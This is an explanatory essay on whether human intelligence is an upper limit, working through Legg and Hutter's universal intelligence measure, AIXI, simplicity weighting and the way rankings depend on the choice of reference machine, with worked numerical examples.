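# Is human intelligence an upper limit? What follows if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments

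## The definition and the different meanings of "upper limit"

Whether human intelligence is an upper limit depends on what kinds of mind are possible. One view is that people are at or near the top of the scale, so any smarter mind could be only slightly smarter. Another is that people hold an ordinary place on the scale, above other animals but far below the most intelligent minds possible. Choosing between these views requires a scale that isn't defined by comparison with people, and the familiar tests of human intelligence don't provide one. IQ testers set the average person's score at 100 and report how far above or below it someone falls. Such a score can rank two schoolchildren, but it has little meaning for a machine or for an animal with different senses.

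*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the artificial intelligence (AI) theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a scale of intelligence for any system. Its informal definition is: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A program that acts at random, a dog, a person and a chess computer all have a place on this scale. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In an episode of the company's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he asked whether human intelligence is going to be the upper limit of what is possible, and answered "absolutely not". Whether he is right depends partly on facts about brains and computers, and partly on what the question means.

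### Where the definition comes from

Legg and Hutter's survey *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Some are narrow, such as the psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking". Another psychologist, Edwin Boring, held that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Most of the definitions share three features: intelligence is a property of an individual interacting with its surroundings, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when goals and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combined these features into their own definition.

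The definition does not mention reasoning, planning or learning. Legg and Hutter regard these as means, because an agent that lacked them would fail in many environments. A measure of success across environments therefore already takes them into account. They add that intelligence could also result from capacities that humans do not have. A definition that listed human faculties would put humans at or near the top by construction, and so would answer the question of an upper limit without any evidence.

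Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six kinds of definition and found no consensus in the field. Chen preferred a definition that combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that Legg and Hutter's approach assumes that performance in very different environments can be meaningfully combined into a single measure. Someone who rejects that assumption will think there is no single scale that humans could be at the top of.

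### Agents, rewards and a game with two coins

The definition involves an agent, environments and goals. An agent is an animal, a person, a program or anything else that receives information from its surroundings and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rule that determines how well the agent is doing.

The agent needs a way to find out what its goal is. One can explain a task to a person in words, but this works badly with a dog and not at all with most machines of the kind that Legg and Hutter had in mind. They therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. At each step the environment sends the agent a reward, a number that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, but that goal is completely flexible because one can attach the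 reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2). The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing otherwise. Here the player is the agent and the guess is its action. The environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. It sends back an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (one dollar or zero).

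An agent's policy is the full rule it uses to choose its next action from everything it has seen so far. With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and two heads and no heads each come up a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess 1" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, while "always guess 2" earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing 2 is better when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.8, always guessing 2 earns an average of 64 cents a round, compared with 32 for always guessing 1.

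The player does not know p in advance. A more flexible policy is to count the heads and change the guess when the coins seem to favour one side. Over a long game, this earns close to 50 cents a round with fair coins and close to 64 with the loaded ones. Each value of p is a different environment, and the counting agent does well in more of them than an agent that always makes the same guess. This is a small example of what Legg and Hutter mean by a wide range of environments. Their formal score, universal intelligence (written Υ), covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

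In the fair-coin version, past tosses carry no information about the next one, so no player, human or machine, can average more than 50 cents a round. A person who notices that one head is the most likely result can already do as well as any other player. So human performance can be the upper limit in one environment without being the limit across the whole range.

### What counts and what does not

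Only results count under this definition, but Legg and Hutter want to measure the success one could expect from a policy across many situations, so that luck in a single case has little influence. They describe a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has settled on "Yes", without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer in that round. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

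Under this definition, how an agent gets its results doesn't affect how intelligent it is. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, apparently without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent in their sense if it did well in a wide range of environments, however absurd its construction. They give a similar answer to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a system that appears to understand a language but does not. If understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already includes it. If it never does, it is irrelevant to what they set out to measure. The same applies to consciousness and emotion. An agent also gains nothing by resembling a person, whereas in the Turing test, a machine trying to pass for human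 in conversation may have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic.

So consciousness is not evidence that humans rank highest on this scale, unless it helps them achieve goals that other agents could not. A machine that scored far above people would not necessarily be conscious or wise.

Legg and Hutter's definition also leaves out efficiency, which is a more contested choice. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An agent scores higher on their measure if it learns quickly from what it observes, but the amount of brain tissue, electricity or computing time it uses doesn't affect its score. The best-known rival definition, in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), treats skill as only the output and defines intelligence as the efficiency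 with which a system acquires skills, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond what these have prepared it for. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sums this up as capability per unit of input.

Chollet's definition changes the question of an upper limit. Suppose a program outperforms people at a thousand different tasks after practising each for the equivalent of many human lifetimes. On Legg and Hutter's scale, its trained abilities would be strong evidence against a human limit. On Chollet's definition they might count for little, and the question would be whether any system could gain more skill than a person from the same starting knowledge and experience. Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that one should benchmark general AI against humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman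 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts the speed and efficiency of learning first, but rejects human performance as the natural reference point.

### Four questions in one

"Is human intelligence the upper limit?" can mean at least four things: whether the scale of intelligence has a top, whether any physical agent could reach it, whether anything could exceed humans, and, if so, by how much. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open, and two terms from mathematics help to distinguish them.

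An upper bound is a level that nothing on the scale exceeds, whether or not anything reaches it. A maximum is an upper bound that something does reach. For example, the sequence 1 − 1/n, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on, begins 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Every member is below 1, so 1 is an upper bound, but the sequence has no maximum because each member is followed by a larger one. The gain at each step is 1/(n(n + 1)), which falls from 1/2 at the first step to less than 1/100 at the tenth and about 1/10,000 at the hundredth. If the scores of possible agents followed this pattern, they would have an upper bound, but there would be no best agent. A better agent would always be possible, though the improvements would become smaller and smaller.

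Two claims about intelligence are easy to confuse. The human ceiling claim is that no possible agent could be much more intelligent than humans. The unboundedness claim is that for every level of intelligence that an agent could have, a higher one is possible. (Despite its name, the unboundedness claim does not require scores to grow past every number. It would be true of agents that scored 1 − 1/n, since what it rules out is a maximum.) People who reject the human ceiling claim sometimes slide into the unboundedness claim, as if one had to be true. Both can be false, and in fact every combination is possible, as some invented scores show:

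| Human ceiling claim | Unboundedness claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Humans score 0.88 and the best possible agent scores 0.9 |
| True | True | Humans score 0.99; a better agent is always possible, but all score below 1 |
| False | True | Humans score 0.3; a better agent is always possible, with scores that approach 1 |
| False | False | Humans score 0.3 and the best possible agent scores 0.9 |

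The human ceiling claim deliberately includes the word "much". An agent slightly better than every human would show that humans are not the maximum, but it would still leave them very close to the top. How large a gap must be to count as "much" depends on the units of the scale, which is a separate difficulty.

"Possible" also has more than one meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, considers it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence. It also accepts that the scale has an endpoint, an ideal agent called AIXI. If AIXI counts as a possible agent, then on this account there is an upper limit, and it is above human intelligence. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and real systems can only approach it from below, so there may be no best agent among those that someone could build.

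AI progress might also stop well short of what physics allows. Ord, who studies what happens when AI systems help to build their successors, distinguishes several kinds of ceiling. The highest comes from the limits of intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose a game that favors its opponent. Resources impose another, because the solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below those of the best possible hardware and algorithms, and training data may lack information that certain skills require. The process may stall even earlier because of a weakness in the system that began it. If AI progress stopped near the human level, one would need to know which of these ceilings was responsible. A shortage of training data, for example, would be a limit of the method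 used and very little evidence about what minds are possible.

### Which humans?

The definition must also specify which humans it refers to. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is an ill-defined standard, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. This is a good reason to qualify the word, and saying which humans are meant largely answers the objection. There are four main candidates for the standard.

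The lowest proposed upper limit is the intelligence of the average person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks, and Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median individual. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg gave a similar definition of "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. This standard is a weak candidate for the upper limit of intelligence, since exceptional people already exceed it in many fields.

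A more demanding standard compares a system with the best person at each task, such as Einstein in physics and Mozart in music. No individual has ever had this combination of abilities. Legg reserves the term "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of what human minds have achieved. The mathematician I. J. Good used a related standard in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever" (quoted in Ord).

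People can also do far more with tools, such as a library and a computer, than without them. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance is therefore not a fixed standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent machine at any task by building one and giving it the task. No evidence could then refute the claim that human intelligence is an upper limit, but only because "human" would include the machines. A useful comparison has to specify which tools people may use.

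Finally, one can compare a machine with humanity as a whole, or at least with large organised groups. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't first build a superintelligence of their own.

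A machine could pass the average person long before it passed a group like that, so evidence about one comparison does not carry over to the other. Legg and Hutter did not say where on their scale any of these humans would fall. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. They thought this was difficult to know without experiments.

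## What the formal measure says about the top of the scale

The informal definition leaves open whether the scale of intelligence has a top. The formula that Legg and Hutter built from it has a highest possible score, and they identified the agent that gets it. The mathematics is much less useful for working out how far people fall short of that score.

### The formula, term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

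Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's success in it, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Σ means adding up weight times success over all environments.

Success is the agent's total reward, averaged over any chance events in the environment. Totals are hard to compare when one agent earns early and another earns late. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and a second agent that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and is ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards should count.

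A common solution is discounting, which makes each reward count for less the later it comes. But if rewards lose 5% of their value each round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require longer planning. Any other fixed rate has the same problem. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

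The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, because a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest, since nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them and most would have little structure to learn from. They know of no physical law that would put the real world outside the class they chose.

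K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical string of a trillion random digits has no description much shorter than itself. The same idea applies to environments: a program for the Two Coins Game is short, and one for a busy hospital would be enormously long. (The exact lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs.)

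Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. One can think of the weight as the chance of writing the environment's program by tossing a coin for each bit. That chance is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program and about one in a million for a particular 20-bit program. Legg (2008) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that Υ is the agent's expected performance when the environment is drawn from this distribution.

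Simple environments weigh more, partly because equal weights for infinitely many environments would have an infinite total. Any weights with a finite total must eventually favour simplicity, since there are only finitely many programs of each length and the weights have to shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. But halving the weight with each bit is a choice, which Legg and Hutter base on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights are meant to ensure that agents which apply Occam's razor do better on average.

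*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. Any weights with a finite total would give the scale an upper bound, so this disagreement does not affect whether the scale has a top. It does affect where people would fall on the scale, because the weights determine how much each ability counts.

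Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. The measure assigns this environment a tiny weight because it is complex, yet every agent succeeds in it. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is fairly short, although no existing computer could finish running it. An environment with this opponent would be simple by this measure but very hard for the agent.

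### A worked example with three environments

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a sum over a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. A sum of this kind can be small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and that the agents have these invented results:

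| Agent | Simple environment (1/2) | Medium environment (1/4) | Complex environment (1/8) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7375 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.794 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Most possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The person's total is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.0625. The specialist scores higher than the person and the machine in the complex environment but has by far the lowest total, because it fails everywhere else.

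A small gap in total scores is weak evidence of a small gap in what agents can do. The machine does almost twice as well as the person in the complex environment, which could make a great practical difference if that environment were, say, designing a vaccine. Yet its better performance there raises its total by only 0.056, and the person already has 84% of the maximum possible total. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that people are close to the top of this scale and that the machine is just slightly better.

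The example exaggerates this effect because it has only one environment at each level of complexity. In the full sum, each extra bit halves a program's weight but can also double the number of programs, so complex environments can count for more in total than the table suggests.

### From random choice to AIXI

Legg and Hutter illustrate the scale by comparing a series of agents. An agent that acts at random is at the low end, and only an agent trying to fail would reliably do worse. The random agent collects some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

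Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also gets a very low score, because the one environment where it does extremely well has a small weight and it can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg adds in his thesis that a program that can only learn to continue the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outrank Deep Blue, because very short programs generate those sequences. He accepts that this is counterintuitive, but thinks such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros.

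A basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue because nearly every environment contains some regularity that it can use. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. In the Two Coins Game, it would learn which guess earns the most reward.

The basic learner fails when success depends on what it did before. Suppose an environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between two actions, "up" and "down", but the basic learner's table does not record its last action. A learner that keeps statistics on the last two rounds can discover the pattern.

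Even the learner with a longer memory looks only one reward ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with a playground slide, where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one sliding down. The rewards shrink over time to keep the total below 1. In the first two rounds, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that maximises only its next reward will rest, while a planner that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb and so score higher still.

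The ranking is clear because each of these learners can adapt to every regularity the one before it could use, and to some others. Legg and Hutter admit that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to tell which has the higher score.

The series ends with AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially gives each one the probability 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then works through all possible future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI does not need a separate instruction to explore. It tries unfamiliar actions when what it learns is likely to increase its later reward, and stops when it knows enough.

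No agent has a higher weighted total reward than AIXI, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. For example, a game might have two buttons and allow a single press. In one environment only the left button gives a reward, and in another only the right button does. An agent that cannot tell which environment it is in should press the button rewarded in the environment with more weight, as AIXI does. If that is the left button, AIXI gets nothing in the second environment, where a program that always presses the right button does better.

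Experience also affects the comparison. AIXI starts with no observations, whereas an adult has had decades of them. Genewein and colleagues argue that one should compare a trained AI model with AIXI only after giving AIXI the same training data. The same applies when comparing AIXI with a person. An adult might easily beat an inexperienced AIXI at making breakfast, but this would not show that the adult was the better learner.

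### A top that no computer reaches

Success in each environment is at most 1, and the weights on the environments add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every agent scores strictly less than 1, because the computable environments include a "hell" that gives no reward whatever the agent does. They also include a "heaven" that always gives the maximum reward, so no agent can score zero.

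One agent reaches the highest level of the measure. This isn't true of every upper bound; the sequence 1 − 1/n, for example, gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Leike and Hutter use a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less and the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step. An optimal policy always exists under these conditions. Roughly, this is because there are only finitely many ways to play the first k steps, and what happens after step k matters less as k grows. A series of better and better policies can therefore be chosen to converge on a single policy, which has the highest possible score. AIXI is defined as the optimal policy. Legg writes that its score is an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware and algorithms.

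But no computer can run AIXI. Finding the complexity of an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce it. Some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will. Leike and Hutter conclude that no computable policy reaches the maximum.

Computable policies can still come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. This follows from Leike and Hutter's Theorem 11, which has a short proof. Because later rewards count for less, for any small margin, such as 0.01, there is some number of steps k after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than that margin. A finite table can list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first k steps, and a computer can follow such a table. An agent that follows it for k steps and then does anything at all will score within 0.01 of AIXI.

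If rewards lose 5% of their value at each step, 90 steps are enough for a margin of 0.01. Even if the environment could send only two different signals, the table would need about 10²⁷ entries. The theorem proves that a suitable table exists but gives no way to fill it in. Such an agent would be an extreme version of Block's look-up machine.

The theorem implies that for every computable agent there is a better computable one. Any computer program scores below AIXI, and a large enough table would give another program that closes half of the gap. The unboundedness claim is therefore true among computable agents, although their scores never pass a fixed level. It is false if AIXI also counts as a possible agent.

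In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that computable agents had a provable upper limit on intelligence below AIXI's. Theorem 11 rules this out for agents with unlimited time and memory. Real machines have limited time and memory, so physics could impose a lower limit on them. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

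If a computer could in principle simulate human behaviour, then some program would score higher than the cleverest person. But it might score higher by only a millionth, so Theorem 11 is compatible with the human ceiling claim.

### Perfect play in tic-tac-toe and chess

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered what an upper bound on intelligence would mean for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far beyond the human level. He wrote that, at face value, the existence of a maximally intelligent agent makes such an explosion impossible. He tested this claim on imaginary worlds that contain only one game.

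In a world of tic-tac-toe, the goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. Perfect strategies exist, and programs can easily learn them by playing against themselves. Once an agent plays perfectly, it cannot become any more intelligent in that world. A faster computer would only make the same moves sooner. Many people have mastered tic-tac-toe, so in this world humans are already at the top.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. A player could find it by following every line of play to the end, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. But there are far too many lines to search in practice, so chess programs can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and that one could easily design a game beyond any computer in the accessible universe.

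Tic-tac-toe and chess both have a best possible strategy, but we can't tell from that how close the best human players come to it. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the gap in chess could have been small or large, and finding out required evidence from actual play.

Hutter also asked whether intelligence could explode in the chess world despite the upper bound. Suppose perfect play has intelligence 1, and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Measuring intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, where I is the original score, gives the same programs scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, and these scores rise without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter regards this as a mathematical explosion but probably not a real one. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.001 higher on it is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

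He is less sure about the real world, which is vastly richer than chess. He suggests that the scale of intelligence there might be unbounded, though it need not be. Even if Υ is the right measure and AIXI is its upper bound, very small differences near the top could matter a great deal. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. Hutter calls this analogy weak, but it fits the worked example above, in which the totals differed modestly but the results in the complex environment differed greatly.

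### Where people might come

Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but did not settle where humans belong in their series of agents. They suggested that the human position might not be very high, which reflects the breadth of the measure, since most computable environments look nothing like the world in which humans evolved.

In a master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) made a rare attempt to give people and a program the same test of this kind. The test had seven environments, each a network of three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. A player earned a reward by landing in the same cell as Good and lost points by meeting Evil, so the main task was to predict where Good would go next. Players had 350 moves in total, from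 20 in the smallest environment to 80 in the largest, and the test was meant to take a person about 20 minutes. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that gradually builds a table of how good each action is in each situation.

People did no better than the program. Insa Cabrera warned, with good reason, against reading this as a real comparison of intelligence. He had chosen the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, whereas each person took the test once. Seven environments with the same two characters are also a very narrow sample of all computable environments. A simple table-building program cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a test on which it matches people leaves out most of what people can do. The result does show that people do not always outperform a program when a task lacks familiar objects and language.

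Hutter leaves open how close people are to the upper bound. They might be so far below AIXI that the rise of machine intelligence would look like an explosion to them, even though it would eventually level off. Or they might already be close to the bound. In that case, machines with enormous computing power, but with senses and means of action comparable to ours, would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. People might even be able to record what such machines did, play it back slowly and understand it.

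Hutter observes that behaviour which once seemed irrational often turns out to be rational once one identifies the right goal, so people may already be near-optimal at achieving their goals. He writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." His observation is a reason not to treat every apparent human mistake as evidence of low intelligence. But it does little to show that people would score highly on Υ, because the environment sets the goal in that measure, and someone who sensibly pursues a different goal still misses the reward.

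Hutter bases his doubt on a comparison with other animals. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and neither difference is just one of speed. He sees no good arguments that humans should be close to the top of the possible biological scale, and still less that they should be close to the top of a scale that includes software. By extrapolation, he finds it plausible that machines or enhanced humans could be much more intelligent. This is a reasonable argument about where the burden of proof should lie, but it is not a measurement. The comparison shows that intelligence can rise a long way from a low starting point, but not how much further it could rise.

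## How the choice of environments and scale changes the answer

Hutter's comparison of people with dogs and worms takes for granted that people do better in the environments that count. Legg and Hutter's informal definition does not settle how much each environment counts, and until someone decides, most pairs of agents have no ranking. The earlier example with three invented environments shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the weights are 1/16, 1/16 and 3/4 instead of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

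| Agent | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/16, 1/16, 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7375 | 0.4875 |
| Machine | 0.794 | 0.825 |
| Specialist | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Most possible | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The specialist, which succeeds only in the complex environment, now easily outscores the person. The person's share of the maximum falls from 84% to 56%, although no agent behaves differently.

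The machine does as well as the person in two of the environments and better in the third. It therefore stays ahead, and no choice of weights could reverse the order. Cases this clear are easy to find among three environments, but there are none when the range includes every computable environment.

### An equal weighting that ranks nobody

Weighting every environment equally, which might seem fairest, is possible only when the number of environments is finite. For one such case, Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that every agent gets exactly the same score. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a fixed number of internal states and a table that lists the reward, observation and next state for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine can be in the same state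 twice.

A game with two buttons and a single press shows why. If each button gives a reward of either 0 or 1, there are four possible environments: both buttons give 1, only the left one does, only the right one does, or neither does. Each button gives 1 in two of the four, so every player averages 1/2. Adding a second round doesn't let any player do better. For every environment in which a certain button gives 1 in round two, there is another that is identical except that this button gives 0. A player who reaches round two has seen the same things in both, and so can't tell the two environments apart. Hibbard's proof pairs up environments in this way for every state and action.

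Wolpert and Macready had proved a similar "no free lunch" theorem about search algorithms in 1997. With Hibbard's equal weights, people, dogs and tossed coins all tie for the top score. He points out that the ban on repeated states is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never returns to the same state. The equal weights are much less realistic, because they describe a world in which the past carries no information about the future and nobody could learn from experience. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past. One way to do this is to give simple environments more weight, as Legg and Hutter do.

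### How a reference machine can favour one agent

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, which depends on the reference machine. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if a translator comes first, so an environment's complexity differs between two machines by at most the length of a translator. A translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference for an environment that takes billions of bits to describe, but there is no limit on how long a translator can be.

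Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write the results as a string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to print that string. We can design a second computer that prints it when the program is the single digit 0. If a program starts with 1, the second computer runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is still universal, but on it the string has a complexity of one bit, and the string's weight rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to 1/2.

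Hibbard used the same trick on environments. He showed how to build a universal computer that gives any chosen environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others combined as little weight as one likes. Suppose the program for chess against a grandmaster is the single digit 1, and every other program begins with eleven zeros. The other environments then have a total weight of at most 1/2,048. If Deep Blue always wins, it scores at least 0.5, while a person who always loses scores less than 0.0005.

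### An ideal agent that scores near the bottom

AIXI has the highest score only on the reference machine that defines it. Leike and Hutter proved that it can score extremely badly on others. Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and adds one special environment to the usual mixture. As long as the agent does nothing, the special environment behaves as the mixture would. If the agent does something else, it receives no reward from then on.

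Suppose a reference machine gives the special environment 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. An AIXI that takes its initial probabilities from this machine starts out 99% confident that any action would be disastrous. While it does nothing, it never gets evidence against this belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Its expected future reward from acting is less than 0.01, so it does nothing for as long as it expects a future reward of at least 0.01 from doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call these initial probabilities a dogmatic prior.

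Corollary 13 follows from choosing a policy that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy copies it for any chosen length of time, so it also scores close to the minimum.

Corollary 14 keeps AIXI the same but changes the measure. One can describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

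By Corollary 15, an ordinary agent can score almost as high as the ideal agent. If the reference machine has a dogmatic prior for some computable policy, the ideal agent copies that policy for a very long time, so the two scores are nearly equal. A policy of doing nothing can therefore be very nearly the most intelligent one.

These results also apply to people. If a program could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, then on some reference machine no agent scores even a millionth higher than that person. The construction in Corollary 14 gives another reference machine on which the same person scores almost nothing while many other agents score nearly 1. Whether human intelligence is an upper limit therefore depends on the reference machine.

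One could try to rank agents without weights, placing one above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, as the machine did in the table. A policy that no other policy beats in this way is Pareto optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this does not distinguish it from other policies, because Leike and Hutter later showed (Theorem 18) that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

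To see why, suppose that policy B did at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. The two must act differently in some situation. Some environment leads both into that situation, then gives the maximum reward for ever after A's action and nothing after any other action. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy has such environments, which Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments", so no other policy can match it everywhere and beat it somewhere. Without weights, we therefore cannot rank any agent above people, or people above a program that does nothing.

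Predictors are less vulnerable than agents to a bad reference machine. With any reference machine, the ideal predictor, which uses the same simplicity weights as AIXI, makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the number of errors can still be arbitrarily large. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent may never learn what an untried action would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and explains that a bad choice of weights can prevent this.

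More exploration helps, but it carries risks. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which eventually earns, on average, as much reward as is still possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it has to try actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be dangerous. This standard avoids the choice of machine, but it is a poor test of intelligence, because an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap it cannot escape, where even a very low reward may be the best still available.

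### Why nobody has found a natural machine

One could reply that nobody would choose these reference machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste.

Müller tried to measure how natural a universal computer is, starting from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. In his example, an unnatural computer can imitate an ordinary one by putting a 1 in front of every program, but the ordinary one needs a million-digit string to imitate the unnatural one. He defined a random walk among universal computers, in which each computer reads random digits and the walk moves to whichever computer it then imitates. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure how natural the computers were. But he proved that no such shares exist, because the walk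 can drift for ever along an endless series of universal computers in which each one almost always imitates the next.

Müller also concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine would run into a more general problem. Two physicists might record the state of a gas in different ways, one listing positions first and the other velocities. The same state then corresponds to different strings, which can have different complexities, and nothing in the mathematics favours either way of recording it.

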